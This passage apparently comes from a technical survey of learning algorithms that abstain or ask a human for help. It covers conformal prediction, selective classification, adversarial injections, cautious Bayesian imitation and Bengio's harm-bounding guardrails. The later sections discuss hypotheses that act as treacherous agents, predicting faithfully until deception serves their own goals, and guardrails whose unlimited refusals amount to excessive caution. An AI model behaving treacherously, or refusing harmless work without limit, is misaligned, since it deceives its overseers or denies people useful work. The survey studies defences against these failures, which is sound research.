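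The conformal guarantee forces a learner to reveal an ambiguity only if the ambiguous cases are more common than the permitted errors. Suppose one picture in a hundred is an American tank in sunshine, both in the calibration set and in use, and every other picture fits both tank rules. A classifier that goes by brightness gives nearly all the calibration pictures a score close to zero, so the threshold is close to zero too. Each sunny American tank gets the set {Soviet}, which is confidently wrong, yet the learner's sets contain the right label 99% of the time, more often than the guarantee requires. The operator could calibrate separately on sunny American tanks, but she would have to know beforehand that they matter. If the calibration set has none because nobody photographed any, exchangeability fails and she has no guarantee.

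### Bayesian and conformal intervals under a wrong prior

Bayesian intervals also contain the truth at the stated rate if the prior is right. In *Comparing the Bayes and typicalness frameworks*, Melluish, Saunders and colleagues (2001) tested what happens when the prior is wrong. ("Typicalness" was their name for the conformal approach.) They generated inputs with five features, each between −10 and 10, and drew five weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each label was the weighted sum of the features plus noise with the same standard deviation. They ran the experiment ten times, with 100 training examples and 100 test examples each time.

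Both learners used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of *a* times the sum of the squared weights. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior under which the weights have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√a. The correct prior has *a* = 1, so setting *a* to 10,000 makes the standard deviation 0.01, a hundred times too small.

The conformal learner didn't need a separate calibration set. To test a possible label for the new case, it refitted the regression with that label included and rejected the label if the new case's error was among the largest. An efficient algorithm made it unnecessary to test every possible number.

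| Share of labels inside the 90% interval | Right prior (*a* = 1) | Wrong prior (*a* = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | About 90% | About 15% |
| Conformal | About 90% | About 90% |

The Bayesian intervals were almost equally wide under both priors, and a rough calculation shows why so few labels fell inside them. With 100 examples, the heavy penalty shrinks the estimated weights to about a quarter of their true size. The typical error is then nearly 10, while the interval is only about 3.3 wide. It would have to be about 30 wide to contain 90% of the labels. A bad prior therefore widens the conformal learner's intervals, but it makes the Bayesian learner's intervals miss labels more often than their stated error rate.

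On real data, the Bayesian intervals were too narrow for the fuel consumption of cars. For Boston house prices, both the Bayesian and the conformal intervals contained enough of the labels, but the Bayesian ones were much wider. In classification, a Bayesian method was overconfident on data that violated its prior assumptions and on a standard set of heart-disease records. When the prior was right, Melluish and colleagues found almost no difference between the two approaches.

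The 15% figure comes from an extreme prior, and a careful Bayesian would have noticed the problem. Under that prior, labels should typically lie about 1 away from zero, but the real ones were about 13 away. The experiment still shows that a Bayesian interval has no built-in protection against a bad prior. The conformal intervals were protected, but the test data came from the same source as the training data, as their guarantee requires.

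### Answering some cases and declining the rest

*Selective classification* returns to abstention, so the learner gives either one label or none. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, who developed a theory of the noise-free case in 2010, described such a learner by two numbers:

coverage = P(the learner answers)

risk = P(the answer is wrong, given that the learner answers)

In El-Yaniv and Wiener's terms, Khani and colleagues' unanimous parser had lower coverage than the standard parsers but also lower observed risk. In work on conformal prediction, "coverage" instead means the probability that the prediction set contains the right label.

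A conformal guarantee doesn't directly limit the risk. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a 95% method gives one label in 60 of 100 cases and both labels in the other 40. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all five errors may fall among the 60 definite answers. An operator who acted on those answers would then face a risk of 8.3%.

If the true rule is in the class and labels have no noise, a learner can reduce its risk to zero by answering only when the whole version space agrees. No other error-free strategy abstains less often, according to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023). KWIK's enumeration algorithm and Rivest and Sloan's reliable learner use the same strategy. The theory of selective classification also describes how often such a learner abstains when its inputs are i.i.d.

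Suppose a lift carries every load up to some limit and refuses anything heavier. A learner that has seen it carry 400 kg and refuse 460 kg must abstain on loads in between. In the KWIK setting, the environment can keep choosing loads from the shrinking gap, so the number of abstentions is unbounded. If the loads are instead i.i.d., consider the first n of them. Only the heaviest load carried and the lightest refused could fall in the gap left by the others. Each of the n loads is equally likely to have come last, so the learner abstains on the nth load with probability at most 2/n. Over a thousand loads, the expected number of abstentions is therefore at most about 14.

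For other simple classes, a learner that must avoid every error may have to go on abstaining forever, even with i.i.d. inputs. Suppose the answer is "yes" inside one unknown interval and "no" outside it, and the learner has seen only "no". A tiny interval could contain the next input and none of the earlier ones, so the learner has to abstain again. Goel and colleagues describe the general condition with the *star number*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a base rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the base rule on that input and none of the others. If the star number s is finite, an error-free learner abstains at most about s log T times in T rounds. If it is infinite, as it is for intervals, then for some distributions the learner abstains on a fixed share of its inputs however long it runs.

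Allowing a few mistakes solves the problem for intervals. The learner predicts "no" for an input between two labeled "no", predicts "yes" for an input between two labeled "yes", and abstains otherwise. Once it wrongly predicts "no", it has found the interval and can't make that mistake again. With d intervals instead of one, it makes at most d mistakes, and its abstentions grow only with the logarithm of T.

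### Ordinary inputs mixed with injected ones

Goel and colleagues built this idea into a model of streams in which only some of the inputs are i.i.d. In each round, an adversary either lets nature draw an input from a fixed distribution or injects one it chooses. The learner can't tell which happened. It predicts or abstains, then sees the label, which is always correct. A wrong prediction counts against the learner wherever the input came from, but an abstention counts only if nature drew the input.

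*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, by Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), motivates this accounting with the example of processors that guess which way a program will branch and start work early. A wrong guess wastes computation, while waiting loses the head start. That loss matters for ordinary programs but not for inputs an attacker made up.

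The bounds depend on how flexible the hypothesis class is. A class *shatters* a group of inputs if it contains a rule for every way of labelling them, and its *VC dimension*, d, is the size of the largest group it shatters. The load-limit class has d = 1 because it can label any single load either way, but no limit makes the lift refuse 400 kg and carry 460 kg. The class of single intervals has d = 2.

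Goel and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the natural distribution. The learner can then measure how much it still has to learn by the probability that the surviving rules shatter k fresh natural inputs. Here k starts at d and decreases as the learner makes progress. When an input arrives, the learner computes what this probability would become if the label were "yes" and if it were "no".

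- If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. When k is chosen properly, natural inputs seldom have this effect, because it would mean that the surviving rules often shatter groups of k + 1.
- Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger value. If the prediction is wrong, the smaller value applies, so the measure falls by at least 40%.

Every mistake therefore removes a good part of the remaining uncertainty. Goel and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes by d² log T and the expected number of abstentions that count by 6d, however many inputs the adversary injects. They conjectured that the factor d² could be reduced to d, and Blanchard and colleagues proved this by combining all the values of k in one measure. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound on expected mistakes falls from about 1,400 to about 480, and the bound on expected abstentions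 from 60 to 2.

Goel and colleagues note that their algorithm for this model has the same guarantees even if the label stays hidden after an abstention, because it learns what it needs from its mistakes. A KWIK learner, by contrast, learns only when it abstains and isn't allowed to make mistakes.

### When the learner doesn't know the natural distribution

The assumption that the learner knows where its natural inputs come from is a strong one. Without it, the learner has only a mixed record of natural and injected inputs, and never finds out which were which. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this ignorance unavoidably worsens the learner's performance, even in a class with d = 1.

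The proof uses a hidden path through a large tree. With a million rounds, the inputs come in 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and each block corresponds to one step along the path. Every input in a block is one of 1,000 branches, and the learner has to say whether it is the one branch that continues the path. One block, chosen at random, is natural and the rest are injected, but the learner can't tell them apart, so an abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. Until the right branch turns up, predicting "no" has a similar chance of being wrong. Whichever the learner chooses, the expected number of mistakes and abstentions that count is at least a few hundred over the whole run. For the same number of rounds and d = 1, a learner that knew the distribution would make at most about 48 mistakes and 2 abstentions that count.

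*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its injections in advance. The algorithm runs many simple learners, each of which treats a different small group of past inputs as natural. At least one learner's choice is correct, and the algorithm combines their predictions to do nearly as well as a good learner. Blanchard and colleagues then closed the gap between this algorithm's performance and the best possible. The table shows how the combined number of mistakes and counted abstentions grows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

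| Result | Hypothesis class | Growth | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | d = 1 | √T | 1,000 |
| Edelman and Goel | Straight-line boundaries in the plane | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Yu and Blanchard | Any finite d, injections fixed in advance | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Any finite d, injections fixed in advance | √(dT) | 1,000 × √d |

An operator can also accept more mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions, or the reverse. For any α from 0 up to 1, Blanchard and colleagues' learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d × T^(1−α) counted abstentions over T rounds, and they prove that no learner can do better for every class. With a million rounds and d = 1, α = 1/3 gives about 100 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions, again ignoring constants. Limiting mistakes to a fixed number as T grows would mean allowing abstentions on a fixed share of the natural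 inputs.

The results are weaker against an adversary that reacts to the learner, as the Soviets do when they disguise their tanks. For linear boundaries in p dimensions, Blanchard and colleagues' bound includes the term p⁵ log⁵ T. With p = 2 and T = 1 million rounds, this term is about 16 million before any constant factor. That is more than the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing at that scale, although it shows that learning is possible in the long run. Yu and Blanchard left open whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable against such an adversary.

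These guarantees all assume that labels are free of noise. In her 2025 master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Carolin Heinzler relaxed this assumption for threshold rules like the lift's load limit. In her model, each label has a fixed chance of being flipped, so the learner can no longer discard a rule because of a single label and has to decide when it has seen enough to narrow the class. She proved bounds on both kinds of error and corrected inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs.

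The free abstentions are harder to accept if a person has to deal with each declined case. An adversary could inject a million strange pictures, and a learner that declined them all would have a perfect score while its operators drowned in requests. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, instead charge a cost c for every abstention and hide the label afterwards. Their learner chooses among K experts, each with its own rule for predicting and its own rule for abstaining. Over T rounds, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most

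√(2(c² + 1) T log K)

With 100 experts, a million rounds and c = 0.1, that is about 3,050, or 0.003 per round. The bound holds wherever the inputs come from, even if no expert is right. But it is relative to the best expert, so if all the experts classify by brightness, the learner can satisfy it while mislabelling every sunny American tank.

### Errors that the learner cannot undo

Adding up errors makes sense only if the learner can recover from each of them. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell dropped that assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in its round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run, so even small risks compound. The learner may ask a mentor what to do, and Plaut and colleagues assume that what it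 learns about one input carries over to similar ones.

They show that, in general, even with this help, any learner either keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master in the ordinary setting, where it can recover from every mistake, they give an algorithm that avoids this choice. Its regret, meaning its shortfall compared with the mentor, and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero as the run gets longer. Unlike a KWIK bound, this guarantee allows the total number of questions to grow without limit.

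## Bayesian learners that abstain with a guarantee

A Bayesian learner can also have a worst-case guarantee. Its designers have to assume that the prior assigns some minimum weight to the true hypothesis, and the learner has to use that minimum to decide whether to ask.

### A minimum weight for the truth

Suppose the hypotheses are noise-free rules and the true one has a prior weight of at least α. The learner can then keep only the rules with a prior weight of at least α and run KWIK's enumeration algorithm on them, answering only when all the rules not yet ruled out agree. Prior weights sum to one, so it keeps at most 1/α rules, including the true one. The learner therefore makes no mistakes and outputs ⊥ at most 1/α − 1 times.

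With α = 0.01, the learner keeps at most 100 rules and asks at most 99 questions, whatever cases it meets and even if the full class is infinite. Differences in weight above α have no effect, so a learner that gives the brightness rule a weight of 0.99 and the tank-type rule 0.01 asks about the first sunny American tank, as it would with equal weights. If the tank-type rule had a weight of 0.009, the assumption would be false and the learner would call every such tank "Soviet".

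Posterior spread can give the same protection if the learner compares it with α. Let m be the posterior weight on the less probable of two labels, so that the disagreement variance is m(1 − m). The true rule's posterior weight never falls below α, because labels only remove other rules. If m is below α, the true rule must therefore predict the more probable label, so that label is right. A learner that asks whenever m is at least α makes no mistakes. This is essentially Chow's rule, with an error counted as 1/α times as bad as a question.

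The drawback is a larger number of questions. Each label removes at least a share α of the remaining weight, and the remaining weight can't fall below α, so the number of questions n must satisfy (1 − α)ⁿ ≥ α. For α = 0.01, this allows up to 458 questions instead of 99, because many rules whose individual weights are too small for them to be true can together make up 1% of the weight. A learner that asked only once m reached 0.1 would ask less often, but it could be wrong about every sunny American tank.

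### The grain of truth as a condition on priors

In a class of a million rules, they can't all have a high minimum weight. Jessica Taylor's grain-of-truth condition, from the talk that MIRI published, compares whole priors instead. Q is the learner's prior over rules and P is an unknown "true" prior. For some number k,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f

The learner knows only Q. Taylor wanted it to classify almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P from the start.

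The condition is the same as requiring that Q be a mixture:

Q = (1/k) × P + (1 − 1/k) × R

R is what remains of Q after subtracting P/k, rescaled to sum to one. The condition ensures that R has no negative weights. If P puts all its weight on a single rule, Q gives that rule a weight of at least 1/k, which is the earlier assumption with α = 1/k.

When P is spread over many rules, the condition still implies that any event with probability q under Q has probability at most kq under P. Suppose the learner answers only when its posterior chance of error is below one in a million. Over 1,000 cases it expects at most 0.001 errors under Q, so with k = 100 the expected number under P is at most 0.1. This bounds only the average over P, and it does not limit the number of questions.

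Taylor gave online supervised learning, where the learner sees labels as it goes, as an example of a setting where her initial results looked good. She did not state a theorem in the talk.

### Choosing which cases to label

The learners described so far can stop at every ambiguous case, but Christiano's imagined system can't, because a person has time to answer only one of its 100,000 daily questions. He asked how the system's predictor could help choose which question the person should answer.

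He assumed that the predictor's total logarithmic loss would be at most 10 bits worse than that of some good-enough predictor, over any sequence of labelled cases. If the system picks its daily question at random, a single bad prediction has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one the person checks, so using up the 10 bits could take about a million bad days. If the system has an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, and good ones make up at least a thousandth of the weight, it can ask each day about the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. That limits the bad days to 1,000. But a powerful predictor may be opaque, with no list of hypotheses to compare.

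Taylor saw another problem, which arises even with a list. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, she supposes that one of n predictors is good and the rest may be "arbitrarily evil". If the system searches for the question the predictors disagree about most, a bad predictor can make it ask a person almost any question, including one that is harmful to ask, by disagreeing with the others about it.

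Her scheme therefore considers only questions that come up naturally. If the predictors that have scored well so far disagree on a question, the system asks the person, returns their answer and scores each predictor against it. Otherwise it gives the consensus answer. A bad predictor may perform well until a convenient question comes up, but it has no way to create that question. If the predictors were noise-free and each was dropped at its first mistake, the scheme would again be enumeration, with at most n − 1 questions. Taylor hoped to prove that her more general scheme wouldn't need many more, but she had no proof.

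The predictors might also disagree when the system can't wait for an answer. Taylor suggests looking ahead for questions that are likely to come up and getting them answered early. This search has to be weak, in that it shouldn't inspect the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of possibilities. Otherwise the bad predictors would regain their influence over what the person sees. But a weak search may miss the rare question that matters, which was Christiano's original problem.

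A third idea of Taylor's, which a colleague wrote up in *Online Learning 1*, is a learner that corrects its own biases. Its experts are rules for changing a prediction, such as "move halfway towards certain rain" or "halve the chance of rain". The learner gives each expert a weight and chooses the prediction that their weighted average would leave unchanged. If the first of these experts has weight w and the second 1 − w, and the prediction is p, then

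w × (p + 1)/2 + (1 − w) × p/2 = p

which gives p = w. If it rains more often than the learner predicts, the first expert's changes would have reduced the loss, so its weight rises and the forecasts rise with it. Over T rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds what it would have been with any one expert's changes by an amount that grows only like √T.

This learner never abstains, and its guarantee concerns total loss, so it could still make a few disastrous predictions. It also requires the score that each expert's version would have received in every round. Commenters noted that finding the unchanged prediction is computationally hard in general. They also noted that Blum and Mansour had published a very similar method in 2007 for linear changes, for which finding that prediction is easy.

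### A cautious imitator

The fullest guarantee for a Bayesian learner that asks for help concerns imitation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study a program that learns to act as a person, the *demonstrator*, would. Earlier theory assumed that the program practises in repeated episodes, with its environment reset after each one. Cohen and colleagues' imitator gets no resets, so one mistake can change everything that happens afterwards.

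The imitator has a countable class of models of the demonstrator, one of which is true. Each model gives a probability for every action in every situation. The demonstrator may act partly at random, so a single action seldom refutes a model outright. At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It computes each model's posterior weight from the actions that the demonstrator, and not the imitator, has chosen.
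2. It ranks the models by weight. A model belongs to the *top set* if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and it takes the action with that probability.
4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities sum to less than one. With the probability left over, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose, and it learns from the choice.

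Here is an example with three models and three actions.

| Model | Posterior weight | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

If α is 0.1, model C has too little weight to be in the top set. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. It never stops on its own. If α is 0.01, C is in the top set, and the imitator asks with probability 0.6. Noise alone does not make the imitator ask. If all three models gave left and right a probability of 0.5 each, the imitator would choose between them at random and never ask.

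As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator is to take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. A model with a posterior weight of α or more is always in the top set, so the true model can drop out only if its weight falls from w to below α. This is rare because, when the data come from the true model, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never rises. The chance that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is therefore at most one in a hundred.

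The bound on questions is less encouraging. Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. Then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum on the left is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often. The total number of questions can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum but the probabilities would not. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which allows about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps on which the imitator is more likely than not to ask, compared with 99 questions in the noise-free case. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

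In their simulation, the imitator needed far fewer questions than the theorem's bound. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and requests restaurants for three clients. Each request specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability that she says yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits if he gets strong evidence that the requests don't match his tastes. Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. It asked about 487 questions per run on average, and no client ever quit. Clients need a restaurant on three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of requests. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions.

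Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about disasters, for settings where the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If the demonstrator would never cause some event, the imitator won't either while the true model is in the top set. If the event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. With two actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the theorem's upper bound on the event's probability under the imitator is below 1 only if its probability under the demonstrator is less than roughly 1 in 10^7,000,000.

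### How small must α be?

The guarantee holds only if α is smaller than the true model's prior weight, and nobody knows that weight. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating it. This problem was the main subject of a long forum discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post announcing their paper.

The post is about the danger that a very large class of hypotheses might include some that contain an agent with goals of its own. Such a hypothesis, which participants called treacherous, could predict the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction would serve those goals. The imitator is a defence because a treacherous hypothesis alone can't make it act. The true model is also in the top set, and the imitator queries the demonstrator if the two disagree.

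One participant objected that the number of questions must grow in proportion to 1/w. Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses and N decisions, and on each decision a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The dissenting hypothesis is wrong every time but one, when it is the true hypothesis and all the others recommend a catastrophe. The learner can't tell which decision this is, so it has to keep asking, up to N − 1 times. This also shows that the limit of 1/α − 1 can't be improved in general. Posterior spread doesn't help, because the dissenting weight starts at just 1/N, and a learner that ignored so small a minority would make the catastrophic decision.

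If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, and the prior halves a model's weight for each bit, then 1/w is 2 to the power of a trillion.

Cohen agreed that his bound was worse than this, but he thought the example unrealistic. He argued that most wrong hypotheses fail on almost any observation at the start. A paragraph of text would rule out at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true one, so the true hypothesis's weight would grow exponentially. The number of questions would then depend on how much weight the treacherous hypotheses have relative to the true one, since they would be the only wrong hypotheses still predicting well.

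The objector replied that this ratio could also be enormous. If the shortest treacherous hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, the ratio is about 2¹⁰⁰, and 100 bits is a tiny difference between trillion-bit models. Cohen's best guess was that treacherous hypotheses would be longer, since they have to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. The objector answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts. For example, a short program might search for a good model of a person and then run it, while the model written out in full would be much longer.

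They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many treacherous hypotheses to make their false predictions at the same few important moments, in which case one question would expose them all. The objector thought competent agents would avoid moments when the learner was likely to ask.

Another participant sketched a way to need fewer questions. The learner discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ, as in the derivation with α, and also assumes that the treacherous ones weigh at most ε in total. It answers if the weight on one side exceeds the weight on the other by more than ε, or if only one side is left, and otherwise it asks. A lead of more than ε means that the harmless hypotheses would have given the same answer by themselves. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly balanced, so each question removes about half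 the weight. After that, at most about ε/δ hypotheses remain, and each question removes at least one. The total is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁴, that is about 113 questions, while the method with no assumption about ε could need 999,999. The saving also assumes that the learner is safe whenever it follows the harmless hypotheses, even if they are mistaken. The objector accepted the argument for demonstrators who don't act at random, and guessed that random behaviour would square the second term. But he still thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

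Other participants doubted that practical systems would resemble this learner, since training a neural network usually produces one model, not a ranked list of them. Training several networks would give a list, but the networks might all make the same mistake. Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A system can also use a top set to veto dangerous actions. In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) imagines a robot in front of two doors, with two theories that fit all its data. Under the first theory, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. The robot should go right, because nobody dies there under either theory.

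In that talk, Bengio suggested refusing any action whose posterior probability of harm is above a threshold. This works if the theories have similar weights. But if the first theory has a weight of 0.1% and the threshold is 1%, the robot may go left.

The following year, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replaced the average with a search for a theory that is both plausible and cautious. They use the same kind of top set as the imitator. Let w be the true theory's prior weight and δ the risk of failure that the designers accept. If α is less than δ × w, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

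true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm that any theory in the top set gives

With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. At α = 0.0004, the first door theory is in the top set despite its weight of 0.001. Under that theory, the left door has a harm probability of 1, so the robot refuses to go left.

The theorem requires a countable class of theories, a true theory with positive prior weight, and an exact posterior, but it does not require i.i.d. data. For i.i.d. data and distinct theories, Bengio and colleagues have a bound that is easier to compute. This bound is the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. It is valid once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

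The top set can also provide protection when no amount of ordinary data will separate two theories. Suppose one theory takes "harm" to mean that harm occurred, and another takes it to mean that the sensors recorded harm. The two agree while the sensors work, so data from that period doesn't change the ratio of their weights. With a small enough α, both are likely to remain in the top set. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the system can refuse to tamper even the first time.

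Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of those features that also appear in a hidden list. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls with several guardrails. Each guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a threshold.

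| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true list | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Posterior average | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds |
| Top set, α near 0 | Few explosions, but blocks nearly every lever and earns little |
| Top set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
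| Top set, α near 1 | Blocks few levers, so explosions are frequent |

Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. At larger values of α, the top-set estimate was still at or above the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer levers. For levers with a true probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low.

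The experiment also favored the posterior average. The simulation drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, and a Bayesian's average probabilities are calibrated under exactly those conditions. The experiment didn't test cases where the truth had a low prior weight, which is where the top set is supposed to help.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of refusals, so a guardrail that refuses every action satisfies it. The KWIK learner and the imitator gradually stop asking questions because they learn from each answer, but a refused action produces no data. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. They also leave open how to compute the posterior for realistic theories, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and how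 to allow for errors in a neural network's estimates, which an agent might learn to exploit.

Later work builds on both the imitator and the guardrail. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) is about systems that maximise a reward but incur a penalty for departing from a trusted base policy, which is often an imitation of people. If the base policy gives an action probability b, the penalty for always choosing that action is log(1/b). An ordinary Bayesian imitator might give probability 0.001 to something no person would do, because it can't rule it out. The penalty is then only about 7, and a large enough reward outweighs it. The cautious imitator gives such an action probability zero if any model in its top set does, which makes the penalty infinite. If α is small enough, the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the demonstrator's real behaviour. With the cautious imitator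 as its base policy, the reward-maximising system must also be allowed to decline to act, as the imitator is.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose training a network to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language and using it as a guardrail for other systems. The training never rewards the network for the effects of its predictions, so that it has no incentive to steer events. They describe their arguments for its accuracy and safety as semi-formal, and both depend on how closely the network approximates the posterior.

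## How many examples, mistakes and questions each approach needs

A learner that must never be wrong has to ask more questions than one that may make mistakes, and sometimes far more. To count them, suppose a lift carries any load up to its limit, a whole number of crates from 1 to 100, and the learner has to predict whether it will carry a given load. Each of the 100 possible limits is a hypothesis. One of them is true, and there is no noise. The learner has no reason to favour any limit, so each gets a prior weight of 0.01.

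### Six mistakes or 99 questions

Take a Bayesian learner that always answers, choosing whichever label has more posterior weight behind it, and suppose it sees the correct label afterwards. When it is wrong, at least half of the surviving hypotheses predicted the wrong label, and the correct label eliminates them all. After m mistakes, at most 100/2ᵐ hypotheses are left. The true one is always among them, so

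100/2ᵐ ≥ 1, which means m ≤ log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

The learner therefore makes at most six mistakes. KWIK's enumeration algorithm makes none, but it can output ⊥ up to 99 times because each ⊥ may eliminate only one hypothesis.

The lift example can produce the worst case for each approach. Suppose the loads are 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 100 crates, and the lift carries them all. Each answer eliminates only one limit, so enumeration needs 99 questions. The majority voter makes at most one mistake on the same loads, since "the lift will carry it" is right until a load exceeds the limit. The voter does worst on loads that split the remaining limits in half. If it is wrong every time, the number of limits falls from 100 to 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, which takes six mistakes. Enumeration would need only six questions on those loads.

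Judged by these worst cases, enumeration is the better choice when a mistake is more than 16.5 times as bad as a question.

When the hypotheses have unequal prior weights, the same argument shows that the voter makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If a learner is given only w as a lower bound on that weight, its limit on questions is 1/w − 1, which is the earlier limit of 1/α − 1 with α = w.

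| Weight of the true hypothesis | Most mistakes, always answering | Most questions, never wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6 | 99 |
| 1/10,000 | 13 | 9,999 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19 | 999,999 |

Halving the weight raises the limit on mistakes by one but doubles the limit on questions. For the trillion-bit model of a person from the forum discussion, the limits are a trillion mistakes and about 2 to the power of a trillion questions.

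The limit on the voter's mistakes holds only if someone corrects them. Under the KWIK protocol, a learner sees no label after it makes a prediction, so the voter could repeat its first mistake forever.

### When "no" teaches almost nothing

For some classes the gap is exponential. Suppose a machine has n switches and starts only if certain switches are in certain positions, while the others make no difference. The rule is a *conjunction* of conditions, such as "switch 1 is up and switch 4 is down".

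A learner that may make mistakes begins with a list of all 2n possible conditions, up and down for every switch. No setting satisfies them all, so the learner predicts that the machine won't start. The first time the machine does start, the learner crosses off the n conditions that the setting violated. Each later mistake removes at least one more condition, so the learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

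Guessing "won't start" works because the list always includes every real condition, so the machine is certain to start when a setting satisfies the whole list. The learner can therefore be wrong only when it predicts failure and the machine starts, and a successful start is the outcome it learns from.

A KWIK learner can't guess, so it must abstain even when the outcome turns out to be uninformative. If every switch matters, only one of the 2ⁿ settings starts the machine. The environment can show one failing setting after another, and each failure rules out only one of the rules that mention every switch. The learner may need to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times before it can be sure. With 20 switches, that is 1,048,575 abstentions, compared with 21 mistakes for the learner that guesses. Li and colleagues gave a weaker lower bound in 2008, on the order of 2^(n/2), or about 1,000 for 20 switches. The 2011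 journal version raised it to the order of 2ⁿ.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses an even simpler class, in which each rule labels exactly one case "yes". With 100 such rules, enumeration may ask 99 questions, while a learner that predicts "no" until it is wrong makes a single mistake. The objector in the forum discussion had a very similar class in mind when he argued that the number of questions must grow in proportion to 1/w, but in his example the single mistake is the catastrophe.

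### Exchanging mistakes for questions

A learner can allow itself between zero and log₂ 100 mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues asked how few abstentions a learner needs if it may make up to k mistakes and sees the correct label every round.

With 100 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, their learner counts the surviving hypotheses that give the minority answer on each case. If there are fewer than √100 = 10, it gives the majority answer. Otherwise it outputs ⊥.

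- Each ⊥ removes at least 10 hypotheses, whichever label is right, so there can be at most 10 of them before the first mistake.
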